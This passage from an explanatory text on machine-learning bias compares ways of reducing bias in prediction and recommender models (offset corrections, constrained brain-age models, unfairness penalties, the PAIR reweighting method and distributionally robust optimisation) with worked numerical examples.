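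In one experiment, a network was trained to predict a gas turbine's hourly carbon monoxide emissions, and all its predictions were then shifted by one constant. On 15,000 test hours, the error in total emissions fell from 785 to 122, while $R^2$ stayed at 0.72. The original bias was only about 0.05 per prediction, too small to affect the squared error noticeably, but it added up over 15,000 predictions.

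That correction used one constant for the whole model. A separate constant for each user or item would address entity-level bias, but each one has to come from far fewer data. Subtracting a user's average error on $n$ validation ratings removes the squared bias and adds the noise of the estimate, $s^2/n$. With the same $s$ of 0.9 and $\tau$ of 0.3 as before, the average change in a user's mean squared error is:

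| Validation ratings per user | Subtracting the full average error | Subtracting the pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.315 | −0.016 |
| 5 | +0.072 | −0.032 |
| 20 | −0.050 | −0.062 |
| 100 | −0.082 | −0.083 |

The full correction makes predictions worse for users with few ratings. The pooled correction improves predictions on average at every size, so removing a constant bias need not increase global error. For trade flows, Poisson estimation does something similar during training by making each country's predicted total match its observed total.

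### Forcing predictions to be right at every outcome level

Subtracting a known constant from a user's predictions reduces that user's bias without changing the variance of the errors. Correcting the pull toward the average, however, requires spreading the predictions out so that they are right on average at every outcome level, and this also magnifies their other errors.

Lee and Chen report how much this can cost when predicting age from brain scans in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained the models on 500 people and tested them on another 500. For kernel ridge regression, a flexible penalised model, their constraint had these effects:

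| | Ordinary model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the distance from the average that predictions miss | 67% | 7% |
| Average error for the youngest quarter, in years | +7.3 | +1.5 |
| Average error for the oldest quarter, in years | −6.3 | +0.1 |
| RMSE, in years | 6.13 | 10.80 |

The Gaussian example predicts almost exactly this increase. If the ordinary model's predictions are conditional means that cover a share $w$ of the distance, the standard deviation of age is $6.13/\sqrt{1-w}$, or about 7.5 years. Stretching the predictions until they cover the whole distance gives an RMSE of

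$$7.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{1-w}{w}} \approx 10.7 \text{ years}$$

where $w$ is 0.33. Guessing the average age for everybody would have an RMSE of about 7.5 years, so the constrained model is considerably worse than not looking at the scans at all. Lee and Chen accept this increase too, which might be defensible for comparing the average brain age of groups but is hard to defend for telling one person how old their brain looks. The corrections to the Netflix predictions likewise lowered EAUC and raised RMSE. Stretching lowers squared error only when the slope of outcomes on predictions is above 1.

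### Adding a penalty for unfairness

Instead of correcting a finished model, a team can change what training minimises. Yao and Huang add one of their unfairness measures to the squared error of matrix factorisation, so that training has to trade the two off. They tested this on the simulated course recommender, with 400 students, 300 courses and preferences between −1 and 1:

| Penalty | Squared error | Value unfairness | Absolute unfairness |
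|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.443 |
| Value | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.177 |
| Overestimation | 0.130 | 0.296 | 0.172 |
| Absolute | 0.205 | 0.535 | 0.267 |
| Underestimation | 0.269 | 0.512 | 0.401 |
| Unequal average predictions | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.453 |

The value penalty more than halved both the error and the unfairness, probably because it uses the students' gender, which strongly affects preferences in the simulation and which ordinary matrix factorisation ignores. Choosing the wrong target can make unfairness worse. In the last row, pushing the average predictions for women and men together increased value unfairness because the two groups prefer different courses.

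The effect was much smaller on real ratings. Yao and Huang used 2,953 MovieLens users who had each rated at least 50 films in five genres. The value penalty reduced value unfairness only from 0.234 to 0.223, and the squared error was practically unchanged, at 0.887 without the penalty and 0.886 with it.

Part of the measured unfairness of 0.234 may be due to chance, so there may have been less unfairness to remove. If a film has 20 test ratings from women and 50 from men, and the errors are as large as in this experiment, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.20 between the groups. An evaluator could estimate the gap due to chance by shuffling the gender labels and recomputing the measure.

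Yao and Huang also warn that when data are sparse, reducing unfairness on the training ratings doesn't always reduce it on new ratings. Users with few ratings are again the hardest to help.

### Giving neglected users and items more weight

Ordinary training gives a user with 45 ratings more influence than one with two. A team can change this by minimising a weighted sum,

$$\sum_u w_u \sum_{i} e_{ui}^2$$

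Setting $w_u = 1/n_u$ gives every user the same total weight, so the model minimises the user-averaged squared error. Heo applied the same principle to items by giving a twentyfold weight to drugs with the same mechanism.

Giving each user equal weight in training adds noise. Suppose the seventy users in the earlier example had the same numbers of training ratings as test ratings, 1,000 in all. With equal weight per user, the fifty light raters' 100 ratings would carry 71% of the weight, and an average over all users would be about as noisy as an average of 193 equally weighted ratings. If reweighting cut the light raters' mean squared error from 2.25 to 1.80 and raised the heavy raters' from 0.64 to 0.74, global RMSE would rise from 0.895 to 0.920, even though fifty of the seventy users would be better off.

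In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026) report that reweighting can instead improve accuracy and reduce bias together. They studied location check-ins (Gowalla), business reviews (Yelp2018) and book reviews (Amazon-Book). About a quarter of the users in each dataset were "power-niche" users, who are more active than the median user and prefer less popular items. These users supplied 38–45% of interactions. Adding their data to a training set improved overall recommendations more than adding data from the same number of other users, though part of their advantage over light users must come from having more data per person.

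Their method, PAIR, gives a user with $d_u$ interactions a total weight of $d_u^{\alpha}$. It also multiplies the weight of each interaction by $d_i^{-\beta}$, where $d_i$ is the item's popularity. If $\beta$ is 0.5, an interaction with an item that 100 people chose counts ten times as much as one with an item that 10,000 people chose. The researchers picked the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that worked best on validation data.

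With matrix factorisation, PAIR raised recall (the share of a user's withheld items that appear in the top twenty) by 20.1% on average and by 23.0% for niche users. A measure of how strongly an item's popularity affects its rank among people who chose it fell by 7.5%. With LightGCN, a neural network that performs much better to begin with, recall rose by only 1.2%.

The weight on active users contributed little to the large gains, as the recall of the matrix factorisation models shows:

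| Dataset | Equal weight per user | Extra weight for unpopular items only | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 0.0976 | 0.1203 | 0.1203 |
| Yelp2018 | 0.0276 | 0.0350 | 0.0344 |
| Amazon-Book | 0.0039 | 0.0040 | 0.0043 |

On Gowalla, an $\alpha$ of zero performed best on the validation data, and at that value PAIR is identical to the simpler method. On Yelp2018, the simpler method was slightly better than PAIR.

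PAIR also reduces the weight of light users, whereas minimizing the user-averaged error would require increasing it. Liu and colleagues report recall for niche users as a whole, so the gains could have gone mainly to active niche users. The study doesn't predict ratings, so it can't show how such weights would affect RMSE.

### Training for the worst-served users

Reweighting requires someone to decide beforehand who is neglected. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) lets the losses decide during training. In its group version, the model minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

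$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_g$ for the average loss of group $g$. Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2024), in *Improving minimax group fairness in sequential recommendation*, point out that this needs group labels and has trouble with users who belong to several groups. They also test a version called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which needs no labels. In each small batch of training data, it finds the examples with the highest losses and updates the model to reduce those.

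In *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience*, Wen, Yi and colleagues (2022) found that distributionally robust optimization (DRO) improved worst-case performance on two large datasets. A streaming variant improved both worst-case and overall performance. Both can improve when the original model makes avoidable errors for the worst-served group.

When the errors are unavoidable, the method has a price. Take the ten people with identical histories, of whom six gave a film 5 stars, one gave it 4 and three gave it 1. Ordinary training predicts the mean, and CVaR training on the worst 30% of losses predicts the middle of the scale:

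| Prediction | Mean squared error, all ten | Mean squared error, worst three |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 3.21 | 7.29 |
| 3.0 | 3.70 | 4.00 |

RMSE rises from 1.79 to 1.92 because the model has only moved error from the three users who hated the film to the six who loved it, without learning anything about who will dislike it. Averaging each user's losses before choosing the users with the highest loss would help, because chance errors partly cancel over many ratings. For users with only five training ratings, the choice would still depend heavily on chance.

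### When only more data will help

None of these methods adds information about a user. In the example above, the pooled offset removes only 18% of the average squared bias with two ratings, half with nine, and 90% with 81. Giving the same two ratings more weight can't change this, because the model then fits them more closely, but they are no better as evidence of the user's taste.

Other information can sometimes replace ratings. On Epinions, the trust method had an MAE of 0.674 for users with fewer than five reviews, but it could predict only 11% of their ratings. The plain average of everyone's ratings covered 93% of those ratings, with an MAE of 0.856. The two errors were calculated on different sets of ratings, so comparing them doesn't measure the benefit of trust exactly. Still, a single statement about whom a new user trusts can make a personal prediction possible when collaborative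 filtering has no data to use.

When an entity's history is too short to reveal what is unusual about it, and neither similar entities nor known characteristics can supply the missing information, the only remedy is to collect more data about it. For Fay, that could mean asking her directly. For a drug whose repeated tests barely agree, it could mean measuring the same cell lines again.
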